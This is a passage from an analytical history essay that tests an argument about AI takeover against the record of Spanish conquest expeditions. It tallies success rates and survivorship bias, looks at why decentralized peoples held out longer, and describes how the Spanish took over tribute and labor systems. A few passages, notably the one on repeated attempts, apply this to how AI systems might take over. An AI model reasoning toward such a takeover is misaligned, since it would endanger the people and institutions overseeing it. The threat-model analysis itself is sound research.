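Hernando de Soto was much better prepared. He had fought at Cajamarca and spent the fortune he made in Peru on his own expedition. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men and 200 horses, at least three times as many of each as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He also used Pizarro's method, seizing one chief after another to get food and porters, but none of these chiefs controlled an empire. In October 1540 one of the captives, Tascalusa, led him to the fortified town of Mabila, where hidden warriors attacked. The Spaniards burned the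 town and killed a great many people, but they lost much of their equipment. Soto died of fever in 1542, and about half of his men reached Mexico by boat the next year.

### From Buenos Aires to the Amazon

The largest failure was in the south, where Pedro de Mendoza founded Buenos Aires in 1536 with well over 1,000 people. Kicza (1992), in *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion*, writes that most of them died of disease, famine or Indigenous attacks within a year. The survivors fled upriver to the Guaraní of Paraguay, who were under attack from their neighbors and saw the Spaniards as useful allies. Together they founded the lasting settlement of Asunción.

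Other companies found nothing they wanted. Almagro crossed the Andes to Chile in 1535, found no wealth like Peru's, and turned back after the cold had killed large numbers of his Andean porters. Francisco Vázquez de Coronado led about 350 Europeans, most of them on horseback, and more than 1,000 Indigenous allies north from Mexico in 1540. They found farming towns and empty plains where they had expected rich cities. Gonzalo Pizarro, another of Francisco Pizarro's brothers, went east from Quito in 1541 to look for cinnamon and gold. About 80 of his 220 Spaniards walked back the next year. Some 50 more had gone ahead to find food under Francisco de Orellana, who followed the Amazon to the sea.

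Francisco Pizarro himself failed before he succeeded. His first voyage ended in hunger. On the second, most of his men wanted to give up by 1527, when a ship from Panama reached them at the Isla del Gallo, off the coast of modern Colombia. Pizarro supposedly drew a line in the sand and invited the men to cross it if they would go on to Peru and its riches. Ellis calls this "a speech that failed" in *Pizarro's 'Line in the Sand,' and our own lines to cross*. By tradition, only thirteen men stayed with Pizarro.

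### The conquest of the Muisca

Spaniards also made conquests well beyond the two empires. In 1536 Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, a 27-year-old lawyer, left the Caribbean coast of modern Colombia with about 800 Spaniards to look for a route to Peru. According to *Los conquistadores* (Restall and Fernández-Armesto, 2013), only Quesada and 196 others survived the year-long journey into the highlands. There they found the Muisca, who had no single ruler, and Quesada set their chiefs against one another. In two years his men gathered about 200,000 pesos of gold and nearly 2,000 emeralds without losing anyone in battle.

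Quesada lost about three quarters of his company, as Ayllón had. If he had found only forest at the end of the march, historians would count his expedition among the disasters. He tried again in another part of Colombia between 1569 and 1572. That time almost 500 Spaniards, 1,500 Indigenous people and hundreds of Africans died, and Quesada was in debt at the end of his life.

The table gives rounded figures for all eighteen expeditions, leaving out Indigenous auxiliaries.

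| Expedition | Company | Lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | About half | Driven off by the Maya |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | 2,000–3,000 in all | More than half | Lasting rule |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | 200 | Unknown | Driven off by the Calusa |
| Alvarado, Guatemala, 1524 | 250 | Unknown | Lasting rule, after long revolts |
| Pizarro, first voyage, 1524–25 | 112 | Many | Hunger |
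| Ayllón, Atlantic coast, 1526 | 600 | 450 | Hunger, cold, disease |
| Pizarro, second voyage, 1526–28 | 160 | Many | Most men went home |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 inland | All but 4 | Hunger, attacks, shipwreck |
| Guzmán, western Mexico, 1529–31 | 300–500 | Unknown | Lasting rule |
| Pizarro, third voyage, 1531–33 | 180, then reinforcements | Few in battle | Lasting rule |
| Alvarado, Quito, 1534 | 500 | Dozens | Snow; Almagro arrived first |
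| Almagro, Chile, 1535–37 | 500 | Few | No treasure |
| Mendoza, Buenos Aires, 1536 | 1,200–2,500 | Most | Hunger, disease, attacks |
| Quesada, the Muisca, 1536–39 | 800 | 600 | Lasting rule |
| Soto, North America, 1539–43 | 600–700 | About half | Attacks, disease, no treasure |
| Coronado, North America, 1540–42 | 350 | Few | No treasure |
| Valdivia, Chile, 1540 | 150 | Few at first | Lasting rule in central Chile |
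| Gonzalo Pizarro, Amazon, 1541–42 | 220 | About 100 | Hunger, no treasure |

### Five success rates

Six of the eighteen expeditions led to lasting Spanish rule over the land they entered, so there were two failures for every success. Kokotajlo's later guess of one or two was therefore about right, and his original denial was wrong.

But the rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Córdoba's voyage and Pizarro's first two were mainly explorations, and without them, six of fifteen expeditions succeeded. Those fifteen expeditions covered ten regions, and four of the expeditions went to the southeast of North America. If all the expeditions to one region count as a single attempt, the Spaniards succeeded in six of the ten.

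| What counts as an attempt | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the eighteen expeditions | Fall of the Aztec or Inca empire | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Any of the eighteen expeditions | Lasting Spanish rule | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| An expedition to conquer or settle | Lasting Spanish rule | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| All such expeditions to one region | Lasting Spanish rule | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| An expedition to conquer Aztec or Inca territory | Fall of the empire | 2 of 3 (67%) |

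The third attempt in the last row is Alvarado's march on Quito, which other Spaniards reached before him. Without that attempt, the success rate is two out of two.

Some of the results are also hard to classify. The historian J. H. Elliott, quoted in lecture notes from the University of Warwick, remarked that Spanish sovereignty in these years was "more effective in some regions than in others". The basic rate of 33% rises to 39% if Mendoza's expedition counts as a success because of the founding of Asunción. It falls from 33% to 28% if Pedro de Valdivia's conquest of Chile counts as a failure because the Mapuche killed him and kept the south.

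The success rate also depends on which expeditions are counted. The Montejo family invaded Yucatán three times and kept a foothold only on the third, so including those campaigns would leave the rate at one in three. Including the earlier conquests of Puerto Rico, Jamaica and Cuba instead would raise it to 43%. Any list is most likely to omit small expeditions that vanished or came home with nothing, so the true rate for all entradas was probably lower.

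### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a method only by the cases in which it worked, because the failures are hard to see. This error is easy to make with the Spanish conquests. Prescott wrote his two histories of conquest about Mexico and Peru, and few people outside the subject have heard of Ayllón, whose expedition failed.

Kokotajlo wanted a third case and predicted, from Cortés and Pizarro, that there must have been similar conquests elsewhere at about that time. He looked, and found Afonso the same morning. A successful prediction is better evidence than a hand-picked example, but this one could only show that another success existed. A search for failed expeditions might have found Narváez just as quickly.

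If each of eighteen expeditions had only a 10% chance of a spectacular victory, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such victory would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, and the chance of two or more would be 55%. About two spectacular victories would therefore be expected even at those low odds. The real expeditions were not independent, since later captains copied earlier ones, but the example shows that the two victories are weak evidence about an expedition's chance of success.

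Failed expeditions don't refute the weak reading of the argument from the conquests, that a small force can take over. Soto's death in 1542 doesn't change what happened at Cajamarca ten years before. But the failures do weaken the strong reading, that such a force is likely to succeed, because on most of these definitions the attackers failed more often than they succeeded. A one-in-three chance of success would still alarm anyone facing it, but it is lower than the two famous victories suggest.

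The failures also bear on Kokotajlo's explanation of the victories, because experience and equipment clearly did not produce conquests by themselves. At least six of the twelve failed expeditions had steel, horses and a leader who had already taken part in a successful conquest: Ponce de León in Puerto Rico, Narváez in Cuba, Alvarado in Mexico, and Almagro, Soto and Gonzalo Pizarro in Peru. The Post Hole's *Myths of the Spanish Conquest* summarizes Restall's view that Cortés and Pizarro happened to run into the most powerful empires. That goes a little too far, because Alvarado was also in Tenochtitlan and nearly lost everything there.

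### Did the hardest targets fall?

Kokotajlo answered the charge of cherry-picking by pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. This is a good reply, because choosing cases by the size of the target, regardless of the result, avoids survivorship bias. Both empires fell. The Tarascan kingdom in western Mexico, which had defeated Aztec armies, could be added, since its ruler submitted to Cortés's men in 1522 without a major battle. These cases matter more than Coronado's expedition to a reader worried about the fate of large, organized societies.

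But two or three cases are still very few. If a company's real chance against such an empire had been one in three, two victories in two attempts would happen one time in nine. The Tarascan case adds less than it seems to, because the kingdom's ruler had just seen Tenochtitlan destroyed. The reply also assumes that a larger state was a harder target, but an empire may have been easier to conquer than a forest full of small, independent towns. Most of the failed companies went hungry, whereas Pizarro's men could eat from Inca storehouses and travel on Inca roads.

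Kokotajlo added that there were no other Indian Oceans for the Portuguese to fail to conquer, but they did fail at important places within and beyond it. He says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but that year Afonso attacked Aden, the port that guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, and could not take it. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese off the coast near Canton in 1521 and 1522. A Times Higher Education review of J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* reports that European states lost more often than they won when they sent large professional armies against the Ottoman Empire.

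### What failure cost

Kokotajlo could also reply that failures hardly matter if the attackers can keep trying. The Spanish Crown could afford failed expeditions because the companies bore most of the cost. Kicza finds that recent arrivals from Spain also joined new companies, so there was nearly always someone willing to go.

Failed expeditions sometimes helped later ones. Córdoba's survivors brought back enough gold to persuade Velázquez to send more ships, and Pizarro's second voyage gave him his interpreters. When Soto landed in Florida, he found Juan Ortiz, a Spaniard whom local people had captured during a search for Narváez. Ortiz had learned their language and became Soto's interpreter.

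Three attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, would give a 70% chance of at least one success if they were independent. But attempts on the same target were not, because the next company usually faced the same difficulties. Four expeditions failed in the southeast of North America between 1521 and 1543. Spain did not gain a lasting foothold there until 1565, at St. Augustine in Florida, and by then the king was helping to pay.

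Failed expeditions also did serious harm to the people involved, even if the losses look small from a distance. A failed entrada could ruin its investors, and its leader often died. Indigenous people suffered heavily on both sides. According to a recent history cited by Dyck, Alvarado forced 1,184 Indigenous people to join his march on Quito, and many of them died in the snow. The people of Mabila helped to wreck Soto's expedition but lost their town.

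This reply also treats the network of Spanish colonies, rather than a single expedition, as the conqueror. Narváez's company could not try again after 1528. Only the network could absorb repeated disasters, and it was far larger than any company, with ports, farms, merchants and tens of thousands of people. The argument from the conquests was supposed to be about a small force. If it depends on repeated attempts, it applies to AI only where one failed takeover would leave other AI systems free to try again.

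## Why decentralized peoples held out longer

The Spaniards took Tenochtitlan two years after they first marched inland, and Cuzco a year after they seized Atahualpa. They needed almost twenty years to conquer northern Yucatán, where nobody ruled all the Maya, and forty to end their war with the nomads of northern Mexico. They never conquered the Mapuche of southern Chile. A college textbook, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, draws the usual conclusion that well-organized empires were more vulnerable to "wholesale takeover" than fragmented peoples. This is roughly right, but some decentralized peoples fell quickly, and some wars lasted a long time for other reasons.

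### Yucatán and the Petén

Northern Yucatán had at least sixteen independent Maya provinces when Francisco de Montejo invaded in 1527. He left garrisons on the east coast and came back to find almost all the men gone. On his second attempt, the Spaniards founded a town at Chichén Itzá, but the local Maya besieged it in 1533 and drove them out. The Spaniards founded no lasting towns until 1541 and 1542, when Montejo's son returned.

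The divisions that slowed the Spaniards also gave them allies. The Xiu lords of Maní joined the Spaniards against their old enemies, the Cocom of Sotuta. When Maní's ruler became a Christian, the western provinces followed him in accepting Spanish rule. The Spaniards still had to defeat the eastern provinces separately in 1546.

Many Maya fled south into the forests of the Petén, in modern Guatemala, where the Itza kingdom stayed independent for another 150 years. Its capital, Nojpetén, stood on a small lake island, which *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom* (Jones, 1998) describes as densely covered with temples and palaces. *The Last Maya Kingdom* (Learn, 2026) credits the Itza's survival to violence, alliances and diplomacy. After Maya fighters killed two Spanish parties in the early 1620s, Spain did not try to reach the Itza again for about seventy years.

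The Itza kingdom fell quickly once the Spaniards finally tried in earnest to conquer it. Its king and his council refused to surrender, and the Spaniards spent more than two years preparing the attack, according to *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom*. Martín de Ursúa's men built an oared warship on the lakeshore, much as Cortés had built his brigantines, and took Nojpetén on 13 March 1697 after a brief battle. By one estimate, disease and war killed 88% of the people around the lake in the next ten years.

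The Itza are a poor example of decentralization. They had rivals around the lake, but they had a king, a council and a capital. Forest, distance and Spanish indifference better explain their long independence.

### The Chichimeca War

Nahuas used the name Chichimeca for several nomadic and seminomadic peoples on the dry plateau north of central Mexico. In 1546 Spaniards found silver at Zacatecas, and the road to the mines ran through Chichimeca country. The historian Philip Wayne Powell dates the Chichimeca War from 1550 to 1590. He thinks the goods carried along the road, especially clothing, attracted Chichimeca raiders.

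For more than thirty years the Spaniards answered with what they called war by fire and blood. Private individuals ran much of it, and soldiers had a reason to keep fighting because they could sell captives as slaves. In 1585 a new viceroy, the Marquis of Villamanrique, began spending the war money on gifts. His main agent was Miguel Caldera, a captain with a Spanish father and a Chichimeca mother, who had already made peace this way in his own district. The Spaniards offered food, clothing, land and farming tools to groups that settled down. In 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families moved north to live beside these groups. Within a decade the war had almost stopped, and the Crown had saved a lot of money.

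Powell's account still dominates the subject, though *Philip Wayne Powell, the Cold War, and the Conquest of Northern Mexico* argues that a "deeply reactionary" ideology shaped his writing. Ruiz Guadalajara's *Capitán Miguel Caldera y la frontera chichimeca* also criticizes how historians have portrayed Caldera, and presents him as a soldier of the king who helped bring about the nomads' domination and disappearance. Forty years of fighting and disease had probably weakened the Chichimeca too, so the same gifts might not have worked in 1550. The Chichimeca held out longer than the Mexica, but most of them ceased to exist as separate peoples during the seventeenth century.

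### The Mapuche

The Mapuche farmed and herded south of the Biobío river in scattered homesteads under local chiefs. Pedro de Valdivia invaded their country in 1550 and founded several towns. In December 1553 the Mapuche killed him at Tucapel. Their commander, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and knew how the Spaniards handled horses.

In December 1598, at Curalaba, a Mapuche force surprised another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, in his camp and killed him with nearly all of the fifty or so Spaniards traveling with him. Over the next six years, the Mapuche destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío or forced the settlers to abandon them. The Crown had to post a permanent paid army on the frontier and fund it with silver from Peru.

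In January 1641 the governor of Chile met a large gathering of Mapuche leaders at Quillín and accepted the Biobío River as the border. The Mapuche promised to return captives, admit missionaries and oppose Spain's foreign enemies. Raiding later resumed, and the Mapuche launched a major uprising in 1655, but Spain never regained most of the land it had lost. The Mapuche kept their independence until Chile and Argentina conquered them in the late nineteenth century.

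### Six obstacles to a quick conquest

Seizing a ruler worked only where people obeyed him, and the Mapuche are the best evidence for this. They chose war leaders for particular campaigns, and the war continued after the Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557 and executed Caupolicán, another famous commander, the next year. Óñez de Loyola had finished the last Inca state by capturing Túpac Amaru in 1572, but the Mapuche had no equivalent ruler to capture. The Mapuche had the same difficulty with Spain, because the Crown replaced both governors they killed.

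The Spaniards could take over an empire's tribute system, but some peoples, such as the Chichimeca, had no tribute or compulsory labor and no chief who could demand them. *The longue durée of Colonial Violence in Latin America* (Gabbert 2012) adds that among many lowland peoples the Spaniards had to create stable leadership before they could rule through it. Yucatán does not fit this explanation, since Maya lords there already collected tribute.

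Peace with one group did not bind its neighbors. If each group has a 90% chance of keeping a peace for a year, the chance that ten independent groups all keep it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, compared with 90% when one ruler can speak for everyone. Real groups influenced each other, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why Spanish officials in Chile and northern Mexico had to keep negotiating. In highland Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped Pedro de Alvarado defeat their K'iche' neighbors and then turned against him. Dyck notes that records long believed lost show a second Kaqchikel uprising between 1533 and 1535.

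Mobile people were also hard to defeat or put to work. The Chichimeca had no city for an army to besiege and could live without stored crops. Farmers in central Mexico depended on their fields and could not leave them for long. The Maya of Yucatán were farmers too, but those who could reach the Petén could take refuge there.

A long war gave people time to adopt horses. The Mapuche built a strong cavalry, and the Chichimeca learned to raid on horseback. Lumen Learning's *Indigenous Efforts Against Colonialism*, a course text, says horses helped many nomadic peoples evade Spanish rule for much of the colonial period. But horses cannot explain how these peoples survived the first attacks. The Mapuche beat Valdivia before they had a cavalry of their own, and the Itza lasted until 1697 without one.

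Finally, Spain had little to gain from some of these places. The Petén had no known gold or silver, and Gabbert observes that in such regions Europeans valued only the inhabitants, whom they often raided for slaves. *Land productivity and colonization*, a statistical study of 136 present-day countries, finds that productive land encouraged colonization, which supports the broader idea that expected profit mattered. The Chichimeca War is a clear exception, because it lasted forty years even though the Spaniards badly wanted safe roads to the silver mines.

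### The Taíno and Vilcabamba

The Taíno of Hispaniola had several major chiefs and no overall ruler, yet the Spaniards broke the main chiefdoms in about ten years. Gabbert writes that the island's Indigenous population had been wiped out by the middle of the sixteenth century, though some people of Taíno descent survived. Gold drew settlers to the island, and most Taíno were farmers with little room to retreat. Those who reached rugged country did better. For example, a chief named Enriquillo held out in the southwestern mountains from 1519 until 1533, when the Crown offered him peace.

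Some peoples in the Americas were less centralized than the Taíno. *Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions* (Arias and Girod 2012) ranks societies by how far their leaders could organize labor and tribute. It puts the Caribbean islanders in the middle group, with the Muisca of Colombia, whom Quesada conquered in about two years. The Tupi-speaking peoples of coastal Brazil are an exception that is harder to explain. Being difficult to govern did not protect people whom the colonists wanted to enslave, and Gabbert reports that Portuguese slave raids rapidly reduced the Tupi speakers' numbers after 1533.

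Vilcabamba is an exception of the opposite kind, a state with a single ruler that lasted 35 years. Steep forested country protected it, and the Spaniards spent much of its first decade fighting one another. To buy peace, they gave Manco's son Sayri Túpac estates near Cuzco in return for leaving Vilcabamba in 1557, but his half-brother Titu Cusi kept the court going.

Vilcabamba counts as a long resistance only if the conquest of Peru was still unfinished in 1572. In a discussion of his predictions, Kokotajlo suggested that a people has been conquered once it no longer has a realistic chance of expelling the invaders. By that definition, the Inca Empire probably fell in 1537, when Manco gave up the siege of Cuzco, and Vilcabamba was a remnant of it.

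The table compares these exceptions with the longer wars. The years run from the first serious invasion to lasting Spanish control or, for the Mapuche, to the treaty of Quillín. The count starts with Cortés's march through the Petén in 1525 for the Itza, and with Manco's retreat for Vilcabamba.

| People | Years | One ruler? | Existing tribute? | Room to retreat? | Cavalry? | Value to Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
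| Taíno of Hispaniola | About 10 | No | Some | Little | No | Gold |
| Maya of northern Yucatán | 19 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Low |
| Vilcabamba | 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little | Low |
| Chichimeca | 40 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Silver nearby |
| Mapuche | 91 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Some gold at first |
| Itza | 172 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Low |

In all five of the longer cases, the people had room to retreat, but in only three did they lack a single ruler. The comparison is not conclusive, because it covers only six cases, chosen because they are well known, and small groups that disappeared quickly left few records. But it suggests that forests, mountains and open plains explain some of the long resistance that historians often credit to decentralization.

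### Statistical studies

Arias and Girod collected data on 444 territories in the Americas. They found that moving from low to high Indigenous hierarchy raised the likelihood of assigned labor, such as the encomienda, by 37% and lowered the likelihood of free labor by 40%. They explain this with a model of a colonist bargaining with a local leader. If the leader headed an established hierarchy, the colonist could replace him without losing much output, so the leader had to accept a smaller share. If people followed the leader personally, the colonist lost more by removing him. This supports the idea that Spaniards could easily use an existing hierarchy, but the study measures labor systems rather than the length of wars, so it does not show that they conquered hierarchical societies faster.

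A worldwide study seems to contradict the rule that decentralized peoples held out longer. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) compared 111 non-European countries, 92 of them colonized by Western European powers. Countries with older states, earlier farming and more advanced technology in 1500 were less likely to become colonies, and those that did usually became colonies later.

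The difference is mostly between continents. Ottoman Turkey and Ming China had strong governments, but they also had steel, firearms and horses. The Aztecs and Incas had governments without those defenses. Ertan and colleagues think this made them easy to dominate, along with stateless peoples in the Americas. The Mapuche and Chichimeca wars count against the claim that stateless peoples were easy to dominate. The study's method would hide such cases, because it gives each modern country a single date of colonization. Mexico's date covers both Tenochtitlan and the Chichimeca plateau, and Guatemala's covers the Petén along with the rest of the country.

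The evidence suggests that among American societies without steel or horses, centralization made a takeover faster once the invaders had defeated or captured the top leaders. It probably also made Spanish rule more secure. Gabbert finds that from the seventeenth century until the late eighteenth, revolts in central Mexico and Peru were mostly small protests against local officials, while large rebellions continued on the frontiers.

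Centralization did not make the first victory easy, because a ruler who could raise an army as large as Manco's was dangerous to a small force. The Spaniards also needed allies and reinforcements.

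## How the Spanish took over tribute and labor

For decades after the conquests, a few thousand Spanish settlers ruled millions of people in Mexico and Peru. They left most local lords in office and made them collect tribute and supply workers for the Spanish.

### The encomienda

Cortés began granting encomiendas to his men in 1522 without waiting for royal permission. The holder, or encomendero, gained no title to land. In central Mexico each grant usually covered an altepetl, a small state, or part of one. In *Complex Municipalities*, Lockhart (1992) traces the modern understanding of the altepetl to Charles Gibson's 1964 history of the Aztecs under Spanish rule, which showed how much of its organization outlived the empire. An encomendero who spoke no Nahuatl could tell the altepetl's ruler what he wanted, and the ruler passed the demand down to district officials, many of whom had recently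 been collecting tribute for Tenochtitlan.

The Spaniards also used Aztec records. Díaz recalled that the conquistadors searched Moctezuma's tribute books to learn which provinces had sent him gold, cacao and cloth. In the 1550s the Crown ordered its officials to find out what towns had paid before the conquest, as a guide to setting their current tribute.

According to Rowe's *The Incas Under Spanish Colonial Institutions* (1957), Pizarro was granting encomiendas in Peru by 1534. For about fifteen years nobody limited what an encomendero could demand. The first fixed assessments, made between 1548 and 1550, were still very heavy. People owed money, food and manufactured goods, and often had to carry them to the encomendero's town house, which might be forty leagues away. They also owed chickens and wheat, which the Spaniards had only recently brought to the Andes.

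In 1550 the encomenderos asked the king to make their grants hereditary forever, reportedly offering him 7.6 million pesos. The Andean lords tried to outbid them, authorizing Las Casas and another friar to offer 100,000 ducats more than the encomenderos' highest offer if the king would abolish the encomienda. The king neither made the grants hereditary forever nor abolished the encomienda.

From 1565 the governor of Peru put a Spanish magistrate, called a corregidor, over the lords of each province. Many corregidores used the post to make a fortune. Around 1741 one of them, Manuel de Elcorrobarrutia, paid 16,000 pesos for a five-year term in Chancay, where the normal salary was 800 pesos a year. He planned to recover some of the money by making local people buy 2,200 mules, although a count in 1754 found only 1,225 able-bodied men in the province. He planned to charge two and a half times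 what he had paid for the mules, and a theologian he consulted judged his prices just.

### The Jauja valley before and after

The Huanca communities of the Jauja valley served first the Incas and then the Spaniards. The table compares the usual Inca obligations with what Spaniards were demanding from the valley by 1570.

| Obligation | Under the Incas | Under the Spaniards |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Work on state fields to fill state storehouses | Tribute to an encomendero |
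| Road stations | Stocking and staffing them for official travelers | The same work, mostly for private travelers |
| Mining | Small-scale work for the state | Labor in silver mines near Huamanga, to the south |
| Other labor | Building, carrying and fighting for the state | Service in Huamanga and Lima |
| Who chose the workers | Local lords | Local lords |

The last row helps explain how so few Spaniards could run the system. Rowe writes that when the Spaniards demanded men, the lords treated the order like one from Cuzco and sent men by rotation, as before. But much of the work now enriched private individuals.

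In the early 1560s the viceroy ordered provinces as far away as Jauja to send men to Lima, where residents hired them in the main square for one real a day. That barely paid for a day's food, and free laborers earned two or three reales. The men from Jauja walked ten days to get there and were not paid for the journey. When the lord of Jauja refused to force his people to go, the authorities jailed him.

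### Toledo's mita

The viceroy Francisco de Toledo expanded this kind of labor draft into a much larger system. Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, had the richest silver deposits in the Spanish Empire, and Huancavelica, in central Peru, produced the mercury needed to refine the ore. Epidemics had made labor scarce and expensive, and the Crown wanted silver output to return to its 1550s level.

*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) describes a labor draft that, from 1573, required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the mines, some of them up to 1,000 kilometers away. The quotas were 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica. Local lords had to deliver the men or pay enough silver to hire replacements. According to *Colonial Organization of Mine Labour in Charcas (Present-Day Bolivia) and Its Consequences*, all men between 18 and 50 also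 owed the Crown tribute in money, whether or not they went to the mines.

*Free and Unfree Labour in the Colonial Andes* calls the mita an Inca system that the Spaniards adapted and expanded. Dell stresses that the Incas had required several months of service a year from nearly every married man in the empire, whereas Toledo chose communities by their altitude and distance from the mines. The Spaniards did keep the rotation of workers and the lords who enforced it.

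The Spanish mining draft may have taken less of a man's time than Inca labor service. If an Inca subject served three months a year, he owed 21 months in seven years, while a man drafted for the mines owed 12. But the mining draft took him much further from home, paid him less than he needed to live on, and came on top of his tribute and other labor.

The quotas also fell slowly as the population shrank. About a third of the Potosí draft worked in any one week. The *Compendio de Historia Económica*, published by Peru's central bank, lists weekly quotas totaling 4,310 men in 1578 and 3,824 in 1633, a fall of 11%. The quota for the province of Chucuito, on Lake Titicaca, fell from 734 to 618. A new census would have reduced the quotas further, and silver production with them. *Viceregal Persistence versus Indian Mobility* finds that a series of viceroys put the census off to avoid this.

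### Dell's boundary study

The mita ended in 1812. To find out whether it still affected living standards, Dell compared districts on either side of its boundary, along a stretch in southern Peru where altitude did not change at the line. Comparing mita districts with the rest of Peru would not have answered the question, because the mita districts were higher and closer to the mines.

This method is called regression discontinuity. In simplified form, her model was

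log(consumption) = *α* + *γM* + *f*(location) + controls + error

where *M* is 1 for a household in a former mita district and 0 otherwise. The function *f* allows living standards to change gradually from place to place, so *γ* measures any sudden jump at the boundary. Dell tried three versions of *f*. The table gives her results for districts within 50 kilometers of the line, with the consumption estimates converted to percentages.

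| Location measured by | Household consumption, 2001 | Stunted children aged 6–9, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | −28% (not statistically significant) | +8.7 percentage points |
| Distance to Potosí | −28% | +7.8 points |
| Distance to the boundary | −20% | +6.4 points |

Dell summarizes the effects as about 25% lower consumption and a childhood stunting rate 6 percentage points higher, in a region where about 40% of children were stunted. The stunting result is more secure because it is based on about 100,000 children in 185 districts. The consumption survey covered only 1,013 households in 52 districts, too few to estimate the effect precisely with the most flexible version of the model.

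Comparing the two sides of the boundary would be a poor test if they had already differed before 1573. Dell checked tax and census records from 1572 and found no significant differences near the boundary in tribute rates or in the shares of men, women and boys. She also left out the city of Cuzco, which lies along the boundary and probably owes some of its wealth to having been the Inca capital. Including Cuzco would have increased the estimated harm.

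Her explanation is that the Crown kept large private estates, or haciendas, out of mita districts because their owners competed for workers. Estate owners exploited their laborers but also protected them from the state and later lobbied for roads. Mita districts still have poorer road connections and more subsistence farmers.

Part of the gap may come from migration. In parish records of 1689, 52.5% of people in a sample of districts outside the mita had ancestors assigned to live somewhere else, compared with 35% inside it. If the people who fled the draft were healthier or more skilled, their departure would also have made the districts they left poorer, and Dell does not have the data to separate this from the draft's other effects. Her study also does not measure the total harm done by the conquest, since Spain ruled both sides of the boundary.

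### Tlaxcala's privileges

The Crown rewarded Tlaxcala with a long list of privileges. Gibson's *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* finds that the Tlaxcalans had petitioned for almost all of them, but that many were honorary and officials ignored others. The most valuable exempted Tlaxcalans from tribute, yet they paid it year after year from 1521. Another excused them from labor drafts outside their province, but they still had to help build the cathedral in Puebla.

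Around 1550 Tlaxcala nevertheless largely governed itself. Few Spaniards lived there, and its council combined elected officials with the four hereditary lords. Gibson has the impression that Tlaxcala's nobles at times almost exploited the Spaniards. He does not extend this to commoners, who owed tribute to those nobles as well as to the king.

By 1600 this arrangement had collapsed. Epidemics had killed much of the population while Spanish settlers and people of mixed descent moved in. The Crown's officials granted the newcomers land despite royal orders against it, and their cattle trampled the Tlaxcalans' crops. Commoners could no longer pay their nobles, and the council could not pay the king's tribute, which had risen. The authorities jailed the council's members, and Tlaxcala's government stopped working for months.

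Tlaxcala's legal status lasted much longer. Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes documents from 1732 to 1808 that record the privileges Tlaxcalans were still defending. *Antiguo Régimen, privilegios y modernidad política* says the province's autonomy was broken during Mexico's war of independence, when the viceroy's officials used an army stationed in Puebla to control it. Some noble families also kept their rank. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* describes don José Salazar, who used his noble status to qualify as a master goldworker in the eighteenth century. The authorities then made him swear to accept only Spanish apprentices.

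### The Huanca in court

The Huanca lords defended themselves in the Spanish courts, at great expense. In 1570 Carlos Limaylla, the lord of Lurin Huanca, read the costs from his khipu for an official inquiry (Khipu Field Guide, *Ymformaçión hecha por mandado de su excelençia sobre los daños*). His community had sued its encomendero for demanding tribute at the old rate after the high court reduced it. It had fought orders to send men to the silver mines and to Huamanga. It had also spent four or five years in a dispute with Hatun Xauxa, its neighbor and former partner in the war against Manco, over who had to staff a road station.

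The worst case began when Spaniards, probably during a scare over an Inca conspiracy in 1565, accused the lords of making lances for a revolt. They held Limaylla and the other leading men in Lima for eight months. Forty-nine people, including five lords, died in the city or on the journeys there and back.

Limaylla's figures total 17,837 pesos and 78 deaths. The community sold livestock, food and coca to raise the money. Its largest expense was 7,070 pesos for Felipe Guacrapaucar, a relative of Limaylla's whom the lords sent to Spain to argue their case, especially against permanent encomiendas. Guacrapaucar learned to write there, and Limaylla complained that he came home and stirred up the whole community with lawsuits. Limaylla was not neutral, since his own nobles had sued him over his share of the tribute, and an inquiry into the harm done by lawsuits was likely to attract complaints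 of this kind. But at least 6,800 pesos was spent on quarrels within Lurin Huanca.

### Were the allies betrayed?

Kokotajlo's post says that the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies, though in one version he adds that he was unsure. The Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised to exempt them from tribute. If he did, Kokotajlo was right about tribute in Tlaxcala, because the Spaniards broke that promise almost at once. Tlaxcala lost its self-government gradually, over most of a century, as the Spaniards came to need the Tlaxcalans less.

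The Crown rewarded some allies, but mostly their leaders. Tlaxcalan nobles received coats of arms and pensions, while Tlaxcalan commoners worked in the labor drafts. The Cañari of Cuzco did better than most because the whole group was exempt from tribute in return for guard duty. Most of the people who had fought beside the Spaniards came under a new ruler's demands, and within two or three generations these were often worse than the old ones.

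### When was the conquest complete?

One reader told Kokotajlo that the Spaniards had not really conquered these lands in the sixteenth century. The reader argued that most people lived under their own authorities and that the silver mines, though hellish, involved only a small fraction of the population. He thought Spanish control was nothing like Germany's control of occupied France or Poland.

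The evidence partly supports him. Dell estimates that only about 3% of the adult men in what is now Peru were serving in the mining mita at any one time, and in 1754 the viceroyalty still had 2,078 hereditary lords. But every man in a mita district was supposed to serve once every seven years, and Spaniards could jail a lord of Jauja for refusing to send workers, or the government of Tlaxcala for failing to pay. The Mexica had also ruled their empire through local lords, so relying on such lords doesn't mean the Spanish had no empire.

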